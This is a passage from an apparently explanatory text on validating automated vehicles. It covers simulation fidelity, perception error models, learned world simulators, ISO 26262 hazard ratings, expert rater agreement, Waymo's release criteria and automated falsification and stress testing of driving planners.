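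Simulating a whole road network avoids having to add up results from separate scenarios. Riedmaier and colleagues describe a study by Kitajima and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of vehicles and pedestrians in part of a Japanese city over a total of 80,000 km. Accidents fell from 859 when all the drivers were human to 156 at the highest level of automation considered. But even if the human drivers covered all 80,000 km, they averaged an accident every 93 km, thousands of times the American rate of reported crashes. The comparison may still be informative, but it depends on how closely the simulated drivers' mistakes resemble real ones.

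### What is real in a simulated test

Engineers can test the cut-in using several set-ups. Model-in-the-loop testing uses computational models of both the driving logic and its surroundings. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software in a simulated world, and hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical hardware, such as the car's computer. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track or road while a simulator adds the other car to the data that the real car's software receives. The real brakes respond, but if the planner brakes too late, there is no collision because the other car is simulated.

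Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that these labels don't specify which parts of a test are real. They therefore record six parts separately: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its software. For the cut-in, a vehicle-in-the-loop test can measure how quickly the brakes respond, but not how quickly the camera would detect the other car if the simulator supplies that car's position. In the review, 48 studies simulated everything they tested, and three used real content throughout. The rest combined the two in many ways or left parts out.

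On a conventional test track, a soft dummy car on a remote-controlled platform can make the cut-in. Everything except the dummy is real, but preparing each run takes time, so the track can confirm only a sample of the simulated results. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), an earlier part of the ISO series, covers how to divide test cases among simulation, closed track and road.

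### Other road users in the simulator

Engineers can easily get realistic traffic in a simulator by replaying a recording. In log replay, the new planner drives a simulated version of the car that made the recording, while every other road user moves as recorded, as in an open-loop test.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that would not happen in reality, from false confidence, which arises when a simulation hides failures that would. Log replay causes both. Suppose the recorded driver left 40 metres to the car ahead and another car cut in. If the planner prefers a 20-metre gap, the replayed car cuts in with almost no room, although a real driver would probably have waited for a larger gap. In another recording, the other driver may have abandoned the cut-in because the car in the main lane accelerated. In the replay, that driver gives way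 even if the planner doesn't accelerate, so the planner passes a test it might have failed on the road.

Riedmaier and colleagues point out that the same flaw limits shadow mode. In this method, new software runs in customers' cars without controlling them, and engineers simulate what its decisions would have led to.

Simulated drivers that react to other vehicles solve this problem. The simplest follow rules, such as keeping a certain distance and braking when the gap shrinks. If they always brake in time, however, they prevent the collisions that the planner's mistakes could cause, and the planner looks safer than it is. Researchers can calibrate the rules on measured traffic, or train the simulated drivers by imitation or reinforcement learning, as they train planners. The errors of learned drivers can then compound, like those of learned planners, until they behave as no person would.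 *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, one of the studies in the review, uses people's preferences to improve simulated traffic, which brings human judgement into an automated test.

### Simulated perception

A simulator can give the planner the exact position of every vehicle. This makes planning easier than on the road, where perception software may detect a car late, misjudge its position or miss it. Engineers can instead simulate the camera and laser-scanner (lidar) data and run the real perception software on it, but this takes a lot of computing and works only if the simulated data resembles real data closely enough.

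A perception error model takes the true scene and returns what the perception software would probably have reported, including realistic mistakes, without simulating the sensor data. Developers fit the model to recordings for which they know the true positions of objects. The errors depend on an object's distance, its size and whether anything blocks the view. They also persist over time, so if the software misses a car in one frame, it is more likely to miss it in the next.

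In the cut-in, the automated car has 1.7 metres to spare and closes in at 10 metres per second, so a further delay of 0.17 seconds uses up the margin. If the perception software processes ten frames per second, missing the other car in the first two frames causes a collision. Suppose the software misses such a car in 10 percent of frames. An error model that treats the frames as independent gives two misses in a row a probability of 1 percent. But if one miss makes the next 80 percent likely, the true probability is 8 percent. The error model would then predict only an eighth of the collisions, even though its error rate per frame is correct.

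### Learned world simulators

Developers need complete sensor data to test an end-to-end system. One source is a three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded drive, but the images degrade when the car leaves the recorded route and its cameras face surfaces that the original drive did not capture. A learned world simulator generates the missing views, using a neural network that produces the next sensor data from the scene so far and the car's actions.

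Waymo (2026) announced such a system, the Waymo World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions and the layout of the scene, including the behaviour of other road users, and can change the weather or time of day with written instructions. For example, they can take a drive in which the Waymo car yielded and find out whether it could safely have gone ahead. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into the kind of data Waymo's own sensors would record.

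Waymo's World Model generates scenes for simulation, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an encounter with an elephant. A fleet would rarely if ever record such scenes, which makes generated versions attractive for testing but hard to check, because there is no matching real encounter to compare them with. Altered versions of ordinary drives are easier to validate. Waymo describes simulation as one of three pillars of its safety work and says its software has driven billions of virtual miles. Its announcement of the World Model includes many videos but gives no measurement of how closely the car's decisions in generated scenes match its decisions on the road.

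Using the same generator for training and testing adds a further risk. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses the generated worlds to train its technology on rare scenarios. If the generator always adds a faint visual peculiarity to vehicles that are about to cut in, a network can learn to rely on it and then do well in every test with the same peculiarity. Testing on real recordings or with an independent simulator would help expose this reliance.

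### Showing that a simulation is credible

No simulation matches reality in every respect, or needs to. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, raises the questions of whether engineers can measure how a simulated test differs from reality and whether that difference affects the test's conclusions.

It gives an example of measuring this difference, in which researchers ran the same planning and control software on a real road and in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car had to follow a path, and the researchers used Pearson correlation and the maximum normalised cross-correlation to measure how similar signals such as the steering angle, the distance from the path and the sideways acceleration were in the two settings.

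Such measures are useful for spotting a poor vehicle model, but a high score can hide differences that matter. Pearson correlation ignores constant factors. If the simulated car always brakes at 6 m/s² and the real one at 5, the correlation can be perfect, yet the minimum gap needed in the cut-in rises from 13.3 to 15 metres and the real car has no margin left. Maximum cross-correlation shifts one signal in time to best fit the other, so it ignores a constant delay. If the real car starts braking after 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5, it needs 15.3 metres and hits the other car. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the more general point that better images may not change the car's behaviour at all, while a small timing difference can reverse the test result near a braking threshold.

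Comparing pass/fail results directly is therefore more convincing. Engineers run the same software through matching scenarios in simulation and on the track, and count how often the results agree. Overall agreement is a poor summary, though. If 990 of 1,000 cut-ins pass in both, and the other ten pass in simulation but fail on the track, the results agree 99 percent of the time even though the simulation missed every failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing all four combinations of passes and failures, and separating routine scenarios from those close to the limit.

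On the track, engineers need to repeat scenarios the car passed in simulation, preferably those it passed narrowly, as well as those it failed. Testing only the failures would show how many were false alarms, but would miss cases where the simulation wrongly showed the car passing.

Many researchers have compared simulation with reality, but few have checked whether a driving system passes or fails the same tests in both. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 of 235 studies made a direct or matched comparison. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight of these gave a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Eighteen tested a planning or prediction system, compared with 40 that tested camera perception. The review cites studies in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different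 results for the same driver-assistance system. Some researchers therefore combine several simulators, which can expose a fault in one of them. However, if the simulators all share an assumption about tyres or drivers, their agreement is weak evidence that the result is right. Four-fifths of the reviewed studies released no code or data, which makes their results hard to check.

Engineers can derive an error bound from matched runs. Suppose they pick 59 cut-ins at random from those on dry roads with speed differences of up to 15 m/s, and run each on the track and in simulation. Suppose also that the simulator never overstates the smallest distance between the cars by more than two metres. Because $0.95^{59}\approx0.05$, the engineers can use the same zero-event calculation as for road miles to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the simulator overstates this distance by no more than two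 metres in at least 95 percent of cut-ins in this range.

Given this bound, the concrete cut-in that passed with 1.7 metres to spare is now inconclusive, and engineers have to repeat it on the track or improve the simulator. A pass with five metres to spare is much more reliable. The 59 runs don't support applying the bound to wet roads or larger speed differences. A new planner may also brake in ways that the matched runs never included, so engineers have to check whether the bound still holds after an update.

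Regulators have begun to require evidence that virtual tests are credible. A regulation on driver-assistance systems, published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle-standards forum, already has an annex on assessing this. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers the subject for driverless cars. The Canadian study *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* developed a way to compare virtual with real test outcomes, checked it with track tests at the government's Motor Vehicle Test Centre, and turned the findings into a qualification procedure.

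In November 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, an international standard for qualifying virtual test environments, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work, and Transport Canada funded the underlying research. Qualification has three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For the cut-in, the first level would presumably concern the agreement between matched runs, the second whether the developers documented and controlled their vehicle models, and the third whether testers stayed within the range where the simulator had been validated.

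Highways News reports that manufacturers can use the standard to support their evidence under UN Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Someone still has to decide how large an error is acceptable for a particular claim. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the standard, welcomed it and said he hoped to see it extended to the latest simulation methods. Learned world simulators may well need such an extension, because retraining can change their errors in cases that earlier matched runs had covered, and engineers may have to repeat those runs.

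## Where experts judge: hazards, driving behaviour and release

Qualified people have to make judgements at many points in validation, such as when deciding how large a simulation error is acceptable. Experts rate how dangerous a possible failure is before anyone tests for it. They review driving that a program has flagged and score paths that a car could have taken. Before a release, they decide whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Experts can consider things that nobody has written into a specification, but they can also disagree widely about the same hazard or clip.

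### Rating hazards

Carmakers assess the dangers of a malfunction with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, a procedure from the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes it, engineers first list a system's possible malfunctions, such as braking for no reason. They then look for driving situations in which each malfunction could cause harm, and rate each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales.

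| Rating | What it asks | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | How serious could the injuries be? | S0: none; S1: light or moderate; S2: severe; S3: life-threatening or fatal |
| Exposure (E) | How often does the situation occur? | E0: practically never; E1: less than once a year for most drivers; E2: a few times a year; E3: once a month or more; E4: on almost every drive |
| Controllability (C) | Could the driver or others at risk still avoid the harm? | C0: generally yes; C1: at least 99% of people could; C2: at least 90%; C3: fewer than 90% |

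The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the function. Hazards below A get the label QM, for quality management, and ISO 26262 adds no requirements for them. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the conversion table from the standard's 2011 edition. For classes 1 and above, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Sudden braking in fast, dense traffic might be S3, E4 and C2, which adds up to 9, or ASIL C. The engineers would then write a safety goal, such as preventing unnecessary braking.

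In a driverless car, controllability generally rises to C3, because a passenger may be unable to take over. The level for a potentially fatal hazard then depends only on exposure, rising from A at E1 to D at E4, so a disagreement of one exposure class changes the level by one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of driving time it takes up. An unprotected left turn, for example, may occur on almost every city drive but last only a few seconds. The German carmakers' association, VDA, has compiled a catalogue of exposure ratings for typical situations, which removes some of the guesswork.

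Khastgir and colleagues measured how much such ratings vary. They recruited twelve practitioners from North America and Europe, eight of them functional-safety specialists who had taken part in committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants worked in three groups of four to rate two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. They did this in four 25-minute rounds, and some changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers gave them rules for deriving severity and controllability from quantities such as speed and time to collision.

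| Round | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without rules | Three different levels, from A to C | Three different levels, from QM to B |
| 2, without rules | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3, with rules | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4, with rules | Still no agreement | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups put the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at the second-highest level, while the third decided that ISO 26262 required nothing special for it. The rules did not settle such differences, because each group still had to decide which collision to imagine. For a pod travelling faster than 16 km/h, the rules gave S2 if the pedestrian was almost standing still and S3 if the pedestrian was walking. The researchers had written no rule for exposure because they expected every group to choose E4, but for the collision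 the groups disagreed more about exposure than about severity or controllability. In the last round, every group rated unintended braking A, but one rated its severity S2 and the others S1. A lower controllability rating can offset a higher severity rating: S2, E4, C1 and S1, E4, C2 both add up to 7.

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) is better understood as the outcome of a discussion than as a measurement. One workshop with twelve people can't show how often experts disagree in general, and engineers on a real project have more time and know the system well. But the workshop's format should have made agreement easier, because the moderators stayed at their tables while the other participants moved between them and spread their opinions.

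One remedy is to have a second team repeat the analysis independently. Khastgir and colleagues considered this impractical in the car industry because of the time and staff it takes. A less demanding version is possible. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether language models can help with hazard analysis, uses real industrial analyses that certified safety engineers produced in workshops. Before labelling them for the benchmark, the annotators practised on the definitions and on difficult cases. Two safety engineers then reviewed each sample independently, and the team resolved their differences. A final check confirmed that each set of ratings led to the right ASIL, which catches errors in using the table but doesn't show whether E4 was right in the first place.

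### Harm without a fault

Cruise's car stopped in the middle of its left turn in 2022 because its software had mispredicted another driver, which can happen without any part of the car breaking. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and assumes that a system is safe when it works as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Its examples of causes include perception failures and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm, and it notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

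The central concept in ISO 21448 is the functional insufficiency, either a gap in the specification or a limit to what the system can do. An insufficiency causes dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs. In the Cruise crash, the insufficiency was presumably the software's weak prediction of drivers who break lane rules, and the triggering condition was a car going straight on from a lane reserved for right turns and buses. Engineers look for such combinations, estimate whether the car's response is acceptable, and, if it isn't, improve the function or restrict its use. Cruise did both after the crash. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance that can affect the car's decisions, so an analysis of a robotaxi service should consider the possibility that a remote assistant wrongly says a school bus has no active signals.

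Experts can evaluate known triggering conditions by testing them, but they also have to judge the risk from conditions that nobody has thought of. Finding new conditions less often is encouraging, but it may only mean that the engineers keep looking in the same places.

ISO 21448 leaves the acceptance criterion open. A developer can derive a maximum accident rate from traffic statistics or use a comparison. For instance, engineers might accept an unwanted steering correction from a lane-keeping system if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, because drivers are known to cope with such gusts. A planner's decision to pull out in front of another car has no such obvious equivalent, so engineers need another way to judge how bad it was.

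### Reviewing and scoring driving

Test programs flag runs with a collision, a near miss or hard braking, and engineers replay them to find out what happened. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo handles problems from road driving and simulation. Reviewers look for the root cause, consider whether the problem is new and how it affects the rest of the system, and rate the worst harm that could plausibly have followed. Rating the worst plausible harm is a good rule because it keeps reviewers from treating a problem as harmless when only luck prevented harm. Reviewers must reach a decision on every problem relevant to a release before the review is complete.

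Reviewing a flagged run usually leads to a repair, but developers need scores to compare planners, and human raters can supply them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 recorded 20-second driving segments, chosen because they show rare and difficult situations. Both programs and people helped select them. In one trial of the method, a program reduced 6.4 million miles of logs to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of what it found.

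Raters first watch a segment and mark the earliest moment the critical event is visible in the camera images. A learned model then proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. A program sorts these by type of decision and gives the raters a varied selection, usually fewer than twelve. The raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate, and score each from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. It loses two points each for problems with safety, legality and reaction time, and one each for unnecessary braking and inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more at their discretion when a path has several problems. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path, but the fixed deductions don't fit that threshold well. A path with only a safety violation would still score 8, the same as a harmless path with unnecessary braking and inefficient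 driving. A path with all five faults would score 2. The scores therefore depend heavily on the discretionary deductions, where two raters are most likely to differ.

The rater feedback score uses these three rated paths to score a planner's own path. It compares positions three and five seconds ahead. If rated path $i$ has $s_i$ points, and the planner's path differs from it by $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ along the road and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ sideways, the planner gets

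$$s_i\times 0.1^{\max(d_i-1,\,0)},\qquad d_i=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances $\tau$ are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They halve at very low speeds. Within the tolerance, the planner gets the rated path's full score, and outside it the score falls quickly. The program takes the best score from the three rated paths at each of the two times, averages the two scores and raises any result below 4 to 4.

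Suppose another car cuts in, and on the best-rated path, which has 10 points, the planner's car brakes and is three metres behind it after three seconds. A planner's path that is 3.5 metres further forward at that moment would put the front of the car inside the other vehicle, but it still gets all 10 points because it is within the 4-metre tolerance. If the planner's path is 9 metres ahead of the rated path after five seconds, then $d_i=1.25$ and the score is 5.6. The average of the two scores is 7.8, which stands unless the planner's path scores higher against another rated path.

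For comparison, the best method that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail averaged 7.99 on the dataset's hidden test. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) listed methods with 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published. A high score therefore shows that a planner chose roughly the manoeuvre that people preferred, but its path has to be checked separately for collisions.

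Scoring against several paths solves a problem with open-loop tests. A planner that waits where the recorded driver went has a large distance error, even if both choices were fine. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between this error and the rater feedback score, and one method with a very low distance error scored well below most of the others. They also checked whether the score rises with changes that should improve driving. A simple model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on difficult situations, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when it considered several candidate paths. These results make the score plausible, but they don't link it to crashes.

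### Ninety percent agreement

A score from one rater is more convincing if a second rater would have given the same one. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters agree, but it can be very misleading when dangerous driving is rare. Suppose two engineers independently review 200 clips, each flags 20 as unacceptable, and both flag the same 10. They agree on 90% of the clips, yet they agree on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them flagged.

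| | Second engineer flags | Second engineer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **First engineer flags** | 10 | 10 |
| **First engineer accepts** | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 clips, or 90 percent. But two people who each flagged a random tenth of the clips would agree on 82 percent, since $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

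$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the second engineer had flagged nothing, the two would still have agreed on 90 percent of the clips, but kappa would be 0.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many unacceptable clips both engineers missed. The second engineer caught half of the clips that the first one flagged. If the two work independently, every flagged clip is really unacceptable, and all unacceptable clips are equally hard to spot, then each engineer finds about half of them. That makes about 40 unacceptable clips, of which the two together found 30 and missed 10. Engineers with the same training probably overlook the same things, in which case they missed more than 10.

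Kappa can be low because one rater was careless, which practice with the definitions can help correct, or because the raters disagree about what good driving is. The score alone doesn't show why they differ or who is right. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined this problem in the safety testing of AI for mental health. Three expert raters agreed poorly on every factor and disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. When one gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones, which random error would not produce. The raters had different professional views of what such an AI should do.

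Raters could disagree about a planner that waits a long time at a junction if one values caution and another cares more about not delaying the drivers behind. Averaging their scores would hide this disagreement. The developer has to decide how raters should weigh caution against delay and write that into their instructions.

### The safety case and its assessors

A safety case organises such judgements and the test results into an argument for releasing the car. The top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on certain streets in Phoenix. Narrower claims should together establish that claim, and evidence supports the narrower claims. For left turns, one claim might be that the planner never starts a turn without an adequate gap. The evidence could include scenario tests, matched runs that measure the simulator's error, and a record of turns on the road. Some engineers draw the argument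 as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which makes unsupported claims easier to spot.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes two kinds of acceptance criteria for the argument. A global criterion limits the risk of the whole operation, and scenario-based criteria limit the risk in particular situations. Waymo's school-bus violations show why both are useful, because they happened even though the fleet had a low injury rate.

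UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, calls for developers of autonomous products to produce a safety case. It lists matters that the argument has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. An assessor of the left-turn claim might ask what happens if a parked lorry hides the oncoming lane, whether the matched runs included wet roads, and whether the evidence came from the current software. Assessors look for gaps in the reasoning and generally don't repeat the tests, so they depend on the developer's data. Competent assessors may also disagree about whether an argument is convincing, just as safety engineers disagree about exposure.

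### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo have published the criteria the company uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready.

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and dealt with the causes they found |
| Cybersecurity | How likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it could do |
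| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their tests, and the risk this leaves |
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scenario scores and the expected rate of violations |
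| Vulnerable road users | All notable events with pedestrians, cyclists and other riders |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether every known software problem has a decision |
| Risk management | Open risks above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring on the road finds new dangers quickly |

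Several of these criteria rely on calculation. For collision avoidance, a program can compare the planner with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, a stricter standard than the average human driver. Each scenario counts for or against the planner, and each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. The planner can therefore do worse than the model in some scenarios and still pass, so people have to choose the groups and minimum scores carefully. Other criteria are qualitative. For vulnerable road users, for example, reviewers look for patterns across all the evidence.

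No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that it is not currently possible to add up all the risks into one number, and that no criterion formally outranks the rest. Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can limit the risk by approving a gradual rollout, capping the mileage or restricting the release to some cities. Failing one criterion seldom blocks a release by itself, although single events have done so in the past.

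The paper gives none of the targets, which Waymo's experts propose and the safety board approves before each evaluation. Waymo published the criteria in May 2025, five months before regulators began to investigate its cars' behaviour around school buses. Without the targets, outsiders can't tell whether the software met a target for traffic violations that was too loose, or whether Waymo's tests underestimated the violations.

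According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how a company should establish readiness. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the release of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in limited conditions but can ask a person to take over. The method combines qualitative analysis with more statistics than Waymo uses, including Bayesian methods. It aims for a positive risk balance, meaning that the system should reduce overall risk compared with human driving. Waymo aims for the absence of unreasonable risk, which is a different goal because a car could reduce overall risk and still create an unreasonable one.

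### What practitioners at nine companies said

Published methods show how companies want to be seen to make decisions. To learn about everyday practice, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners for *In the Driver's Seat*, each from a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The group included testers, engineers, a researcher and managers, with two to twelve years' experience in automated driving. Each video interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and followed a nine-question guide covering topics such as acceptance criteria and the most serious difficulties. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes without a predefined list.

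The researchers concluded that companies decide when testing is sufficient by combining requirements, safety and performance measures, benchmarks and engineering judgement. No interviewee described a universal threshold. One evaluated results against requirements fixed before the tests began, and two used performance and coverage measures to decide whether to test more. Two wanted to see the car behave as expected over enough miles, and one of them described a release in stages, each with its own mileage target. Two said they relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two others said that time and resources affected how much they tested.

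A system analyst in Sweden described building a formal safety argument and still finding it difficult to define "safe enough" in its top-level claim. The interviewees had practical ideas for finding more scenarios and improving simulations. But they reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or to argue that learned systems are safe, and more tests would not solve either problem.

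The study gives a believable picture of how companies make these decisions, but it can't show how common each practice is. The researchers already knew seven of the nine participants or had met them through earlier projects. None of the nine was based in the United States, where Waymo runs its service. Song and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not inspect test records or watch a release decision. They cite two specific interviewees for the statement that experience fills the gaps, although it fits well with Waymo's account. Later interviews produced few new themes, which gives some reassurance that the study captured the range of answers companies of this kind would give.

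### Why developers keep experts, and how they limit the damage

Experts are hard to replace where rules conflict. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that has to partly leave the road to avoid an emergency. A common automatic score would penalise this heavily, while a person can see that it was the right choice. The same score needs the positions and movements of nearby objects to calculate the time to collision, which makes little sense for a flock of birds. People can also recognise that a police officer's gesture overrides a traffic light, or that a driver at a narrow junction has offered to wait.

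Hindsight distorts these judgements. The raters of Waymo's dataset can move forward through the recording and see what other road users did next. If an oncoming driver happened to turn off, a path that crossed in front of that driver looks safe, although nobody could have known the driver would turn when the decision was due. The raters mark the moment the event became visible and write down why they chose that moment. A stronger remedy would be to hide the rest of the recording until they have given a first score. For releases, the equivalent is to set the targets before the results arrive, as Waymo says it does.

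Fatigue is likely to matter because most driving is uneventful, and a reviewer who has watched hundreds of routine clips may miss a hazard. Letting a program filter the recordings first reduces the load, as it did when Waymo cut millions of miles to a few thousand, but then nobody sees the events the filter misses. Second reviewers help if they work independently. A developer can also mix in clips with known answers to measure how often reviewers overlook something, and shorten shifts if the rate rises during the day.

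Commercial pressure can affect every expert who works for the developer. Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry always tends towards lower ASILs, because higher ones make development more expensive. In a borderline case, an expert choosing between exposure ratings E3 and E4 can easily pick the cheaper option without being dishonest. Experts may also feel pressure to approve a release, because a delay can cost far more than one additional test.

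The usual remedy is to separate the people who make the case from those who check it. At Waymo, certified safety experts who had not developed or run the evaluation methods led the team that wrote the safety case. The owners of the methods checked its accuracy, and another reviewer looked for bias. Favarò and colleagues explain that this separation helps find reasons a claim might be false and reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. But they describe the reviewer who looked for bias as internal to the company too. An outside assessor is more independent, though the developer often pays the fee. Publishing the targets would let people with no stake in the release compare them with what happens on the road.

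## Automated search for failures and estimates of their rate

A program can use a simulator to search for a scenario in which a planner crashes, or to estimate how often the planner would crash in ordinary traffic. People often confuse the two. A search program makes crashes as common as it can, so the share of its runs that end in a crash depends heavily on how well it searches. An estimate of the crash rate from those runs has to correct for how much more common the search made crashes.

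In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso, the executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, distinguishes between searching for any failure and searching for the most likely ones. Searching for any failure suits aviation, where even one is alarming, but Corso says that for a car in a city, some pathological situation will always cause a crash. He and his colleagues surveyed nine available tools, and only two did more than search for any failure. One searched for the most likely failures and the other estimated probabilities.

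### Searching for the smallest margin

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement. For the cut-in, the requirement might be that the cars don't touch. The program also needs a margin, a number that shows how close the planner came to breaking the requirement. Let $x$ be the list of parameter values, $X$ the permitted ranges, and $d(x,t)$ the distance between the cars at time $t$. The program then looks for

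$$\min_{x\in X} m(x),\qquad m(x)=\min_t d(x,t)$$

and a margin of zero means a collision. The search is a loop:

1. Choose parameter values and run the scenario.
2. Measure the margin.
3. Use the margins so far to choose values that should give a smaller one.
4. Repeat until the cars collide or the computing budget runs out.

In the earlier example, the automated car closed in at 10 metres per second on a car that entered its lane 15 metres ahead, and had 1.7 metres to spare. If the program raises the closing speed to 10.5 metres per second, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 metres. At 11 metres per second the cars collide.

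A real planner may react to a higher closing speed by changing lanes, so the margin suddenly grows again. A search program that accepts only smaller margins can then get stuck at a near miss, even if other values in the ranges would cause a crash.

Evolutionary search reduces this risk by working on many scenarios at once. The program might run 50 random cut-ins and keep the ten with the smallest margins. It then creates 40 new ones, each by combining values from two of those ten, such as the speeds from one and the gap from the other, and changing a few values at random. It repeats this for many generations. Simulated annealing works on one scenario at a time but sometimes accepts a change that increases the margin, which lets it leave a dead end.

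Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, tested a form of simulated annealing on Baidu's Apollo driving system, using scenario types from Chinese crash records. The search covered 84 percent of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than evolutionary search or random testing did. Calculating this percentage requires knowing all the safety-critical scenarios in advance, which is realistic only for a small set of parameters.

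Reinforcement learning can also choose the values. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation*, simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. They rewarded their program for collisions, short distances and breaches of a safe-distance rule. The program chose a few parameters for the whole scenario. They expected this to produce more realistic movements than methods that intervene at every moment.

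### Stress testing and adversarial traffic

Adaptive stress testing does intervene at every moment. A learning program, called the agent, chooses a disturbance $a_t$ at each time step, such as an error in the position where the planner perceives another car. A probability model $p$ gives the likelihood of each disturbance. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use this reward:

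$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision}\\ -\alpha-c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(a_t) & \text{at every other time step}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $c$ set the penalty for a run without a collision, which grows with the smallest distance $d_{\min}$ between the vehicles. Unlikely disturbances reduce the reward more because their log-probability is lower. After each run the agent adjusts its choices to increase the total reward, so in theory it learns to cause collisions with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

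Warner and colleagues, some of them engineers at Torc Robotics, applied the method to a commercial truck planner that uses rules and optimisation rather than a learned network. In the test, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the program shifted that vehicle's perceived position. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and one lane to the side, the assumed errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and about 0.2 metres sideways. These values are an upper limit that the sensors should meet, so engineers didn't have to measure a particular sensor's errors.

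They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, in which a generative model produces complete sequences of errors. The program keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, then trains the model on them to produce the next set.

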